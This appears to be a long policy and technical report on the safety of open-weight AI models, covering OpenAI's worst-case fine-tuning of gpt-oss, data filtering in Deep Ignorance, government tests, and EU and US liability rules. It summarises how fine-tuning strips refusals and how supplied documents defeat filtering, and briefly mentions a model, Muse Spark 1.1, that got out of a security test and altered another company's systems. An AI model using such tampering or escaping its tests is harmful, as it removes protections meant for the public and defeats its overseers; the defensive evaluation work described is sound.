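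gpt-oss comes in two sizes, and the team concentrated on the larger, which has 117 billion parameters. They trained it to stop refusing, which brought its refusals of unsafe requests close to zero while it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking, and released neither. The attacker they had in mind had technical skill, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not have built a comparable model from scratch. The team used OpenAI's own best training methods, so few real attackers could have done much better at the time.

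The team assessed whether either version reached the High level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Nobody can safely test that directly, so the team mostly used harmless stand-ins, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure. For biology, they compared the scores with those of human experts, three Chinese open-weight models and o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High.

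The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and scored lower than o3 on the rest. It outscored the experts on long written questions but not on correcting laboratory procedures. It generally did better than the other open-weight models, though on most tests at least one of them scored nearly as high.

The extra training made little difference in hacking. The original model had never refused these tasks, and it mostly failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early. No model, o3 included, completed any of five simulated attacks on a computer network without help.

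OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the outside review. The company asked two organisations that evaluate AI risks, METR and SecureBio, and the researcher Daniel Kang to examine the method. The reviewers received a draft of the paper and unpublished details of the data, and had one hour to question the team. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 they had marked as urgent. For example, it added a test based on laboratory procedures that nobody had published online. It declined to repeat all its tests with a more elaborate set-up around the model, because it expected little gain.

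SecureBio also tested the altered model. The model scored about as well as o3 on average on SecureBio's automated tests, but SecureBio judged it less reliable overall.

OpenAI made the final judgement itself. Its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field, even after the harmful training. The company also argued that other open-weight models could already do nearly as much. This second argument is about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond that of models already available.

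### Why the evidence ages

A failed attack doesn't show that other attacks would fail. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and covered only some of the relevant skills, and that their tools were simple. They also say that more pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns most of its knowledge, might have added more than their method could.

The result also depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve three-quarters of a set of professional-level hacking problems. Defenders would probably notice that many attempts on a live system, but an attacker searching public code for flaws could make them in private.

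The weights of gpt-oss will stay as they were in August 2025, while attackers get better training methods, data and tools. The safety evidence can therefore go out of date. A careful safety claim would state the attacker's budget, the kinds of attack and the date.

The comparison with other models became outdated even sooner. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the altered gpt-oss generally did better. Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 then came out during the work. OpenAI tested them and found them competitive, which strengthened its case for release. SecureBio had already finished its analysis, so this part of the argument relies on OpenAI's own measurements.

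OpenAI gave harmful training only to its own model and tested the rivals largely as their developers had released them. The rivals would probably have scored higher with the same training, so the comparison is more likely to overstate what gpt-oss added than to understate it, which supports OpenAI's conclusion.

But small marginal risks can add up to a large total risk. Suppose novices start to get serious help from a model that scores 80 on some test, and the best open-weight model scores 60. Five developers then take turns releasing a model that scores four points higher than the best one available. Each can truthfully say its release adds little, but the fifth model scores 80, enough to give novices serious help. Wallace and colleagues warn of this pattern and say developers must also consider absolute risk.

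OpenAI could make both arguments for gpt-oss because it had found the model to be below High. A month earlier, however, it had treated ChatGPT agent, a closed system, as High in biology. The developer of an open-weight model at that level could not argue that the model's ability was low, and would have to rely on marginal risk or on safeguards that still work when an attacker has the weights.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

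Once a model's weights are released, anyone who runs the model can switch off a content filter that screens its answers. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to build a safeguard into the weights by removing dangerous subjects from the pretraining data. The non-profit EleutherAI, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford collaborated on the work.

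They first searched each document for words on a list of suspicious terms. A small AI model then classified documents with at least two of these terms by whether they were about the unwanted subjects. In the strictest version, they skipped this second step and discarded every document the word search had flagged, about 8% of those in the main training stage and 9% in the final one. The two-step filter needed less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

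The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and varied how strictly they filtered the data. They then tested the models with questions about biology that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need to know.

On the original multiple-choice test, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, while random guessing among the four options would score about 25%. The team therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

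The researchers then attacked their models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subjects. This took about 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance at the end. They withstood more than ten times as much training as models with the best defences that developers add after pretraining.

Harmless fine-tuning produced a similar difference. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly disabled the added defences, but the filtered models did not gain the knowledge that filtering had kept out.

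O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in abilities unrelated to biology on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the models were small and weaker than others of their size, and the filters also removed many harmless documents. A leading model might lose something these tests don't measure, such as its usefulness to a vaccine researcher.

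### When the answer is in the prompt

Filtering failed when the researchers supplied the missing information. They wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in each prompt. The filtered models then answered well. A model that can search the web could find such text without the user's help.

Another defence, circuit breaking, worked better here. It trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing when an unwanted subject comes up. Filtered models with circuit breaking mostly failed the questions even when the supplied text contained the answer. But when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the texts, they defeated every defence they had tried. A developer could therefore claim that the weights lack certain knowledge, but not that nobody can supply that knowledge and use the model to work with it.

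Researchers disagree about how much this matters. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model may add little. Casper and colleagues reply, in effect, that finding the paper takes skill, since human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and the same may be true of AI models. They know of no test that compares large models with and without knowledge of a field on realistic research tasks.

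Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. It seems to work for detailed scientific knowledge, which a model can get only from a small share of its training data. It has not reliably stopped models from producing insults or being willing to help with harmful requests, because neither requires specialised knowledge. Hacking is a harder case because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

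OpenAI's experience shows that the amount of filtering matters. The company removed some hazardous material from the data for gpt-oss and roughly halved its use of several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues tested whether this had helped by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model with similar general abilities for which OpenAI had not halved those datasets. After they trained both models to stop refusing, the two scored about the same in biology.

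Casper and colleagues count this as a failure of filtering and suggest that the details of the method may explain it. A likely reason is that when a developer removes five of the ten documents that contain a fact, a model can still learn it from the other five. Wallace and colleagues add that the result has an upside, since attackers may gain little by restoring the removed data.

### What 10,000 steps are worth

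Many researchers have tried instead to remove knowledge from a finished model, an approach called unlearning. It is cheaper than training a new model, but it has resisted attack poorly. According to Casper and colleagues, developers of these methods often report that their models withstand further training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attacked the models, even the best failed after several hundred training steps.

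This record is a reason for caution about *Deep Ignorance* too, because O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models. But they ran the same attacks on the competing defences, which makes the tenfold advantage more credible than the figure of 10,000. They also published the models, so anyone can try to break them.

The absolute figure is less impressive as a dollar cost. Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics chips, or 34 GPU-hours. At the $2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier for Apertus, that comes to about $70. The attacker in OpenAI's test had at least a million dollars, roughly 15,000 times as much, so the experiment doesn't show how well a filtered model would resist an attacker with that budget.

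For an attacker, data may be a bigger obstacle than computing power. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing collection of biology papers from a set of test materials that cost more than $200,000 to make. An attacker who wanted truly dangerous material would need experts to find or write it, and could not easily hire them. The researchers think this difficulty could be the main protection, but they say nobody yet understands how the effort of collecting such data relates to the damage it can do.

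AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* rates data filtering as one of the two most important measures for open-weight models. The other is an audit in which outsiders have full access to the model and can alter it as an attacker would. These ratings are the best guesses of AISI researchers, some of whom worked on the filtering study. The two measures complement each other because an audit can establish whether the filtering worked.

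### What nobody can measure yet

An assessor who wanted to check such claims would soon run out of agreed methods. In March 2026 Casper and colleagues published a list of 16 open technical problems with open-weight models, and several of them concern claims that a developer might want to put in a safety case:

| Claim | What is missing |
|---|---|
| The worst-case test was thorough | Agreement on which alterations to try, and knowledge of which tests are redundant |
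| The model withstands tampering | A common measure, since researchers variously count steps, tokens, computing power or effort |
| The filter removed the dangerous ability | A way to predict what a model will learn from the data that remains |
| The developer really filtered the data | A proof of training that is affordable for a large model |
| Investigators can identify altered copies | A hidden mark that survives fine-tuning, merging and compression |

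The first gap is probably the most serious. Researchers have mainly studied fine-tuning, but an attacker can also delete parts of a model, merge it with another or use its answers to train a new one. A defence that stops one kind of attack may fail against another, and testing every combination would be impractical. Results also change with small choices in how the tester runs the attack, so two developers could both report resistance to 10,000 steps and mean quite different things.

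Engineers in functional safety have had decades to agree on what a SIL 2 claim requires, and they still argue about how it applies to Linux. Tamper resistance currently has no comparable scale. A developer can report what it tried and what happened, but an assessor has no established standard for judging whether that is enough.

Some open problems concern releasing a model in stages, so that the developer can watch how people use it before giving up control. A company could let users run part of the model on their own computers and keep the rest on its servers, but nobody knows how large the hidden part must be to stop users from reconstructing it. A company could also publish an encrypted model that works only with its cooperation. Existing encryption methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, whereas gpt-oss has more than a thousand times as many.

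Simpler forms of staging need no new technology. A developer can give outside testers the weights early, as the Apertus project did for version 1.5 in 2026, or offer the model as an online service for a while before publishing the weights.

### What developers disclose

Developers differ greatly in how much of this evidence they publish. Casper and colleagues read technical reports from the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face that had released models in 2025, one for each organisation's most popular model of that year. Six of the ten reports mentioned selecting training data for safety, in anything from a sentence to a dedicated section. Only OpenAI reported testing what happens when someone tampers with the model. None of the ten mentioned training for tamper resistance, staged release or ways to trace copies.

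The reports on DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.5, two leading Chinese models, mentioned none of the five measures. A developer may do more than it reports, but an outside assessor can't give credit for undocumented work. Casper and colleagues did not judge how good the reported measures were.

A developer's country doesn't fully explain the differences. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note that the American company Meta released its most advanced open-weight models without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework. They add that, because the industry has no common standard for release, one company may freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

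Commercial incentives may explain part of this. Safeguards in the weights cost money and resist only a limited amount of tampering, and the developer's customers may not notice them. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, proposes that the American government promise to pay developers for open-weight models that meet set criteria for performance and safety. The payment would give companies a reason to invest in tamper resistance, but the government would first need a reliable way to measure it, which is one of the problems Casper and colleagues list.

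### Government tests of the 2026 models

Government institutes such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency NIST, have begun to test leading open-weight models themselves. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that this Chinese model was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026, and that its performance on safeguards and security was mixed.

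NIST (2026) says on its summary page that GLM-5.2 may resist manipulation through prompts better than other Chinese open-weight models, but that people who run open-weight models on their own computers can get around the safeguards. The comparison is therefore useful to a company that wants to build a product on GLM-5.2, but it provides little information about what an attacker could do with the weights.

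The next test came early enough to influence a release. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint evaluation of the model's hacking ability. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, and it helped with offensive hacking without refusing. By September, Hedlin listed it among the most capable open-weight models.

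The planned schedule gave outsiders at most 11 days to test the model before the weights became public. That is enough time for a set of standard tests, but hardly enough for the kind of harmful training OpenAI tried on gpt-oss. Early testing would also provide more assurance if developers stated beforehand which results would make them delay or cancel a release.

### How far open models trail closed ones

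How far open models lag behind closed ones affects how long this evidence stays useful. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. CAISI found a consistent result for GLM-5.2, which matched a closed model from February 2026 in hacking (about four months behind) and one from December 2025 overall (about six months behind). For general ability, AISI estimates a lag of four to eight months, based on other organisations' data.

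Because the lag between closed and open-weight models is short, an open-weight model may be less than a year away from matching a closed model when the closed model's developer finds that it needs strong protection against misuse. That finding gives open-weight developers a few months' warning. They have to filter training data before pretraining starts, and a company that waits for the warning may already have trained the model it is about to release.

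By the same arithmetic, other developers may not be able to reuse OpenAI's argument for gpt-oss for long. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology in July 2025. If the general lag of four to eight months also holds for biology, open-weight models reached that level between November 2025 and March 2026. This estimate is rough because the lag varies between subjects and OpenAI chose the High rating as a precaution.

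One reason for reassurance about gpt-oss in August 2025 was that it still did worse than human experts at correcting laboratory procedures. AISI now reports that the best AI models outperform experts with doctorates at laboratory troubleshooting. Developers of leading open-weight models can therefore no longer assume that worst-case tests will show low ability, and may have to show that their safeguards hold.

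## Who answers in law for open software and open weights

Tests before release can lower the risk that an open-weight model will hurt someone, but they can't eliminate that risk. If someone is hurt, a court has to decide who pays, and the injured person may have had no dealings with anyone who built the product.

In an invented case, a German company sells supermarkets a robot that fetches goods that customers ask for. The robot judges distances with a library (a collection of ready-made code) that a volunteer writes in her spare time and gives away. It interprets requests with an open-weight model that a large AI company published for free. A small firm fine-tuned this model on supermarket vocabulary and sold the result to the robot's maker. The robot drives into a shopper and breaks his hip. He has never seen or agreed to any of the licences for the library or the models.

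### Three European laws

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, determines whether a shopper can get compensation without proving carelessness. Their *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for connected products, and the AI Act, also from 2024, sets requirements for AI models and systems. Authorities enforce these two acts with fines, which don't go to the shopper.

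Each law treats open work more leniently under a different condition:

| Law | Condition for lenient treatment | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Development or supply outside commercial activity | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | No monetisation by the software's manufacturer | Reporting since 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
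| AI Act | A free licence, with public weights and public information on architecture and usage | Duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025 |

As inno3's *Open source and AI* points out, one developer can therefore be exempt under one law and caught by another.

### Why the robot's maker pays first

The shopper's easiest claim is against the robot's maker. He has to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect injured him, but not that anyone was careless. If the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that he has shown to be likely. It also presumes a defect if the robot did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury.

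Under rules set by the European Parliament and Council, a manufacturer that builds non-commercial open-source software into a commercial product can be liable for a defect in that software, even if it wrote none of the faulty code. The software's developer is not liable. For example, the maker could be liable if the volunteer's library reported an obstacle at two metres as being at twenty. This matches the integrator's role in functional safety standards, except that the integrator may now also have to compensate a stranger harmed by the defect.

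The maker can't avoid this liability with a disclaimer, because the directive doesn't allow a contract to limit what an injured person may claim. Disclaimers such as ELISA's and exida's affect only what companies can expect from each other.

The shopper can claim for medical costs and lost income, and for his phone if the robot crushed it. Austrian law has so far made people bear the first €500 of property damage, but Januschewsky (2026) writes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that this deduction will end. The supermarket can't use the directive to claim for its broken shelves, because they are purely business property. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses either. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of a company that sells an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user, under its own brand. The company is liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but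 not if it loses the customer's money.

The directive applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, so the old rules still cover earlier products. Each country must also pass a national law to implement it. Germany's parliament passed one in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release from the governing coalition. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the German law covers apps, other software and AI systems from 9 December.

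Austria will miss the deadline. According to Januschewsky, its government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December. If the accident happened in Vienna, the shopper could not simply rely on the directive against a private company. An Austrian court would have to apply the old law, interpreting it in line with the directive as far as possible. The shopper might also be able to claim compensation from the Austrian state for the delay.

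### The volunteer's exemption and where it stops

The volunteer is outside the directive because she didn't supply her library commercially. Publishing code in an open repository or contributing to someone else's project doesn't change that. Non-profit organisations are also exempt in principle.

She would lose the exemption if she charged for the library. She would also lose it if she required users' personal data in return, unless she used the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A company that sold a supported edition of the library would be a manufacturer, and the shopper could sue both that company and the robot's maker.

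Although the directive doesn't cover the volunteer, it leaves national rules on fault in place, so the shopper could still try to show that she had been careless. He would then have to establish what care a volunteer owes to the customers of a company she has never heard of. He has little reason to try when he can claim against a manufacturer that probably has money and insurance.

### Is a free model outside commercial activity?

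The AI company's position is less certain. It also gave its work away, but the directive covers free products if they are supplied in the course of business. A company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid services, or to weaken a competitor, will find it hard to argue that it did so outside its business.

It is also unclear whether open weights count as open-source software. The European Parliament and Council describe such software as having openly shared source code that users can freely use, modify and redistribute. An open-weight model may come without its training code, and some model licences restrict use. A fully open model from a university, such as Apertus, fits the exemption much better. Courts have not yet ruled on either point.

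If the directive does cover the model, the AI company is the manufacturer of a component. It is liable if the model was defective and made the robot defective. It can defend itself by showing that the fault lay in the robot's design, for example because the robot's maker let a language model control the motors with no separate check on distance. The court would also consider how the AI company had presented its model. A clear warning against using the model to control machinery would help the company, just as assumptions of use help a kernel supplier.

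The small firm that fine-tuned the model is in a weaker position. It sold its version, so it acted commercially. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and supplies it to others also becomes a manufacturer. The firm can escape liability if the defect is in a part that its modification did not affect. This defence is easier to apply to a machine with a replaced motor than to a neural network, because fine-tuning can change every weight and it may be impossible to tell which part was unaffected.

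If several of these companies are liable, the shopper can claim the full amount from any one of them, and the companies have to settle among themselves how much each one pays.

The directive also treats a product as within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. Januschewsky explains that during that time, the manufacturer can be liable for a faulty update or a missing security update. The robot's maker can update every robot over the internet, so it can't defend itself by showing that the software was safe on the day of sale.

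The AI company can publish corrected weights but can't install them in anyone's robot. A court might decide that offering a new version is enough to keep the model within the company's control, or that the company lost control when it released the weights. The second reading would create a bad incentive, because a developer could reduce its later liability by giving up the means to correct its mistakes.

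### Stewards and manufacturers under the Cyber Resilience Act

If the accident happened in 2028 because an attacker exploited a security flaw in the volunteer's library, the Cyber Resilience Act would by then apply in full to the robot's maker. The Act doesn't apply to cars, medical devices or certified aviation products, which have their own security rules, so it leaves out much of the industry that has tried hardest to qualify open-source software.

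The robot's maker must exercise due diligence when it chooses components, including free ones. The European Parliament and Council suggest checking a component's history of security updates, searching public databases for known flaws and running extra tests. If the maker finds a flaw in the library, it has to tell the volunteer, fix the flaw in its own product and send her the fix. It normally has to handle security flaws for at least five years, or for as long as the robot is expected to be in use if that is shorter.

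The reporting duty already applies. Once the maker learns that attackers are using a flaw in its robot, it must warn the authorities within 24 hours, provide more detail within 72 hours, and send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Fermigier (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, adds that a flaw in a component needs reporting only if the product contains the faulty code and can reach it. Removing unused code, which Linux integrators do to limit the safety analysis, therefore also reduces the reporting work.

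Volunteers have none of these duties. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises guidance, adopted by the European Commission in July 2026, that places responsibility for open-source software on the people who publish it and control its releases, not on those who only contribute code. The act doesn't apply to individuals who give software away, and a donation link doesn't normally change that.

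If the volunteer handed her library to a foundation, the foundation would probably become an "open-source software steward". The act introduced this role for organisations that give sustained support to open software meant for commercial use, without being its manufacturer. The seL4 Foundation and the Linux Foundation seem to fit the description. A steward must:

- write down a security policy that encourages secure development and the proper handling of flaws;
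- cooperate with the authorities and show them the policy on request;
- report flaws that attackers are exploiting, as far as it is involved in the development, and severe incidents that affect the systems it provides for development.

Authorities can fine a manufacturer up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but they can't fine a steward for any breach. A steward may not put the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration of conformity, on the software it supports.

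The steward has to have a policy, but the robot's maker remains responsible for whether the library is secure enough. The steward is therefore not the accountable organisation that safety assessors find lacking in open projects. Dividing responsibility this way seems sensible, since the steward doesn't know about the robot, but it leaves the maker with the same work as before.

Some companies sell one edition of a program and give away another, and it is unclear whether they can be stewards for the free one. Fermigier compares the English and French versions of the act, which have equal legal force. The English version defines a steward as a legal person "other than a manufacturer", which would exclude any company that manufactures anything. The French version excludes only the manufacturer of the supported product. The European Commission's guidance is more generous than either version and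 allows a company to be the manufacturer of the paid edition and the steward of the free one. However, the guidance isn't binding, as the Commission acknowledges in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

The act also allows for voluntary security attestations of open-source software, which developers, users or manufacturers could pay for. That would let several companies share the cost of checking one library, much as OSADL hoped to share the evidence for Linux. Fermigier reported in September that no such scheme existed yet and that the EU had published no harmonised standards for the act.

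The act fits model weights poorly because it defines software as computer code, whereas weights are numbers that other code uses. The robot contains both, so its maker has to secure the whole product whether or not the weights count as software. Orrick notes that the Commission may publish separate guidance on how the act relates to the AI Act.

If the shopper was injured because the robot's maker failed to provide a security update, he could use that failure in his claim under the Product Liability Directive.

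### What the AI Act asks of open models

The AI Act's four main requirements for anyone who provides a general-purpose model in the EU are to document the model for the authorities, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a policy on copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. A provider that releases its model under a free licence is exempt from the first two if it meets the conditions quoted by Interoperable Europe. The licence must allow anyone to access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the weights must be public along with information on the model's architecture and use. The summary of training data is still compulsory, which is why AIAL could grade the one for Apertus.

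The relief makes some sense because a good public release already contains much of this information. But that reasoning holds only if developers document the models they publish, and many published models have no model card. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model doesn't qualify for the relief if its licence allows only research or excludes companies with very many users.

The relief does not apply to models with systemic risk. The act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. At 400 trillion useful operations a second, that would take one chip about 7 million hours, which would cost $14 million at $2 an hour. Providers of these models must test them, including by attacking them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. An open-weight developer can do the testing before release, as OpenAI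 did with gpt-oss, but keeping track of incidents is much harder when other people run the copies.

As a rule of thumb, the guidelines also treat someone who modifies a model as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The modifier's duties then cover only the modification, unless the result is a model with systemic risk.

The small firm in the example is far below this threshold, and most attackers would be too. Assuming the same computing power per token, the fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 0.06% of the computing power that trained the original model, one six-hundredth of what would make the attacker a provider. The threshold is a reasonable way to spare small companies paperwork. But it measures how much computing power went into a change, and removing a safeguard takes very little, so it is a poor way to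 identify who made a model dangerous.

The robot's maker has separate duties for its complete AI system, which are heavy if the law classes the system as high-risk. In that case, the maker's suppliers must agree in writing to give it the information it needs. The volunteer is exempt from this requirement because she offers her library under a free licence, but the exemption expressly excludes general-purpose models.

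### The same accident in the United States

American law comes mostly from the states and from court decisions, so the answer could depend on where the accident happened. The shopper would still sue the robot's maker first, because in most states a company that sells a defective product is liable for the injuries it causes, even without proof of negligence. The robot is clearly a product, whether or not the code inside it counts as one.

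Open-source licences generally disclaim all warranties, and American courts often enforce such terms between the parties. The robot's maker accepted the library's licence, so it probably couldn't pass its loss on to the volunteer. The shopper didn't accept the licence, so the disclaimer doesn't bind him. But strict liability applies to people in the business of selling or distributing products, which the volunteer is not, so the shopper would have to prove that she was negligent. He would need to show that she owed him a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused his injury.

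The AI company does distribute things as a business, but it is unsettled whether software alone is a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to treat a book's contents as a product after readers who relied on a guide to wild mushrooms became seriously ill. It suggested in passing that software might be different. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. That company ran the app itself, so the decision offers only limited guidance on weights that someone else downloaded and altered. The European directive similarly counts software as a product but excludes information, including mere source code.

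Deliberate misuse is the hardest case. Suppose a criminal stripped the safeguards from a model that no company had built into a product, then used it to hack a hospital, and a patient died as a result. The criminal is liable but may be untraceable or have no money. The patient's family could sue the AI company that released the model for negligence. The company would argue that the crime, not the release, caused the death. The family would answer that the company could have foreseen such a crime, perhaps citing the company's own worst-case tests.

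European law wouldn't make this much easier. The model might not count as defective just because a criminal altered it, and the family would then depend on national rules about fault. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive to help people prove fault in cases involving AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### Review before release

The United States relies more on government access to models before release. Under a voluntary programme, developers can let officials examine a leading model up to 30 days before releasing it. According to *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026), the programme apparently leaves out open-weight models, partly because the chip maker Nvidia and an association of smaller technology companies led a campaign to prevent restrictions on Chinese open models.

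MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, agrees that a general ban would be a terrible idea but thinks the exclusion makes no sense. His example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got out of a security test through a configuration error and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, which would apparently exempt that version from the review.

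Reviewing open-weight models before release is useful even if users can remove their safeguards within minutes, because a review can also measure what a model can do without them, as OpenAI's test did. After release, a bad result can no longer stop the model from spreading. MacCarthy gives a weaker answer to the common objection that reviewing removable safeguards is pointless. He argues that people can also get around the safeguards of closed models, by fine-tuning them or by training a new model on their answers. This is only partly convincing, because the company that runs a closed model can watch for such attempts and cut off the customer.

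### Export controls after publication

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. It restored them at the start of July. The order had an immediate effect because the models ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights, it couldn't have switched off copies running on other people's computers.

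An earlier American export rule reflected this difference. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a January 2025 rule that covered the weights of certain closed models but excluded published weights. The next administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

Khawam concludes that controls can still work after publication, but only at certain chokepoints. MacCarthy says these are likely to be platforms such as Hugging Face and the cloud companies that rent out computers. American law can reach these firms, and removing a model from them would keep it away from most ordinary users. A determined attacker could still get a copy elsewhere. The larger gpt-oss model, at roughly 60 gigabytes, fits on a memory stick, and an American ban can't retrieve a copy in another country. MacCarthy accepts that foreign servers are a problem and proposes cooperation with China.

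Just Security argues that export controls would require developers to check who their users are, which would destroy open access while doing little about domestic misuse. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the government should give up such controls, and proposes relying instead on the firms that provide access to models. This approach resembles MacCarthy's list of chokepoints, but he would use them to enforce bans, while *Open Models, Closed Minds* argues for keeping open models widely available.

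### Should the developer be liable?

Opponents of developer liability argue that it would end volunteer work and open release. Suppose, in the example, that a fault in the library injures one person a year, at a cost of €200,000, and the robot's maker sells 50,000 robots a year. The maker can cover the cost by charging €4 more per robot. The volunteer gives her code away, so she can't recover the cost through a higher price, and she doesn't know where people use it. Her only protection would be to stop publishing it. The robot's maker would then have to write its own library, which fewer people would test.

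Open-source developers raised this concern about the first draft of the Cyber Resilience Act in 2022. ITPro's *Reprieve for open source industry as agreement reached on Cyber Resilience Act* reports that lawmakers relaxed the rules late in the negotiations. AI companies can make the related argument that a company that charges for a closed model can set money aside for claims, while one that gives its weights away earns nothing from most copies and can't limit their number or supervise their use.

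Supporters of liability answer that if the developer doesn't pay for the harm, the cost falls on people like the shopper and the hospital patient, who never agreed to the licence and gained nothing from the release. A developer that doesn't have to pay also has less reason to spend money on safeguards that its customers may not notice.

The opponents have the better case on the volunteer's library. The shopper can claim from the robot's maker, which chose the library and could have tested it. If the volunteer is exempt, the shopper loses nothing unless the maker is bankrupt and uninsured. The Loop app is a harder case because users build it themselves, so there may be no manufacturer to sue. Tidepool solved this problem for its own version by becoming the manufacturer.

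The same reasoning doesn't protect the AI company when a criminal misuses its model, because there is no manufacturer between the company and the victim. The AI company may be the only party that could have reduced the risk and can pay. But making it liable for every misuse would punish careful and careless developers alike, and would probably lead many to stop publishing weights, including the weights of models that help defenders.

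A duty of reasonable care is more promising. The court would ask whether the developer tested a version without safeguards, filtered its training data where that would have helped, and took account of the test results. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, even from copies that other people had altered at moderate cost. Open-source supporters opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. Any such duty depends on agreement about what careful testing involves, and Casper and colleagues found that researchers don't yet agree on this.

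### Insurance and indemnities

Companies already offer their customers some protection, but it covers little of this liability. Elektrobit sells its Linux with liability included, while Red Hat's indemnity concerns intellectual property. Since 2023 Microsoft and other AI companies have promised to defend paying customers against copyright claims over what their models produce. These promises wouldn't cover a physical injury such as a broken hip, and they don't normally extend to people who download free weights.

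The Product Liability Directive allows a manufacturer to agree not to pass liability on to a small company whose software it uses. The fine-tuning firm in the example could ask for such a clause. The shopper's claim would stay the same, but the robot's maker would bear the whole cost.

The robot's maker will want insurance, and its existing policy may not be enough. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a press release for German insurance brokers, warns that the new law may leave gaps in businesses' cover and urges brokers to check old policies. In the United States, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

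An insurer can set a price for insuring the robot because it knows how many robots the maker has sold, which version of the model they contain and what they do. Insuring the AI company against everything that strangers might do with the published weights would be much harder, because the insurer can't count the copies and one widely available model could lead to many claims at once.

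## An assurance case for an open-weight model, worked through

A judge deciding whether a developer took reasonable care before publishing a model would want to see the developer's reasons in writing. AI companies have begun to write up these reasons as safety cases, a form that Britain's nuclear industry adopted in 1965. How well a safety case suits an open-weight model depends heavily on who will use the model and for what.

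### How safety cases came to AI

In 2024, Clymer et al. and Buhl et al. proposed safety cases for the most capable AI models. Both borrowed the idea from engineering and pointed to its use in other industries. Anthropic and Google DeepMind then included safety cases in their safety policies, and AISI started a research programme on them.

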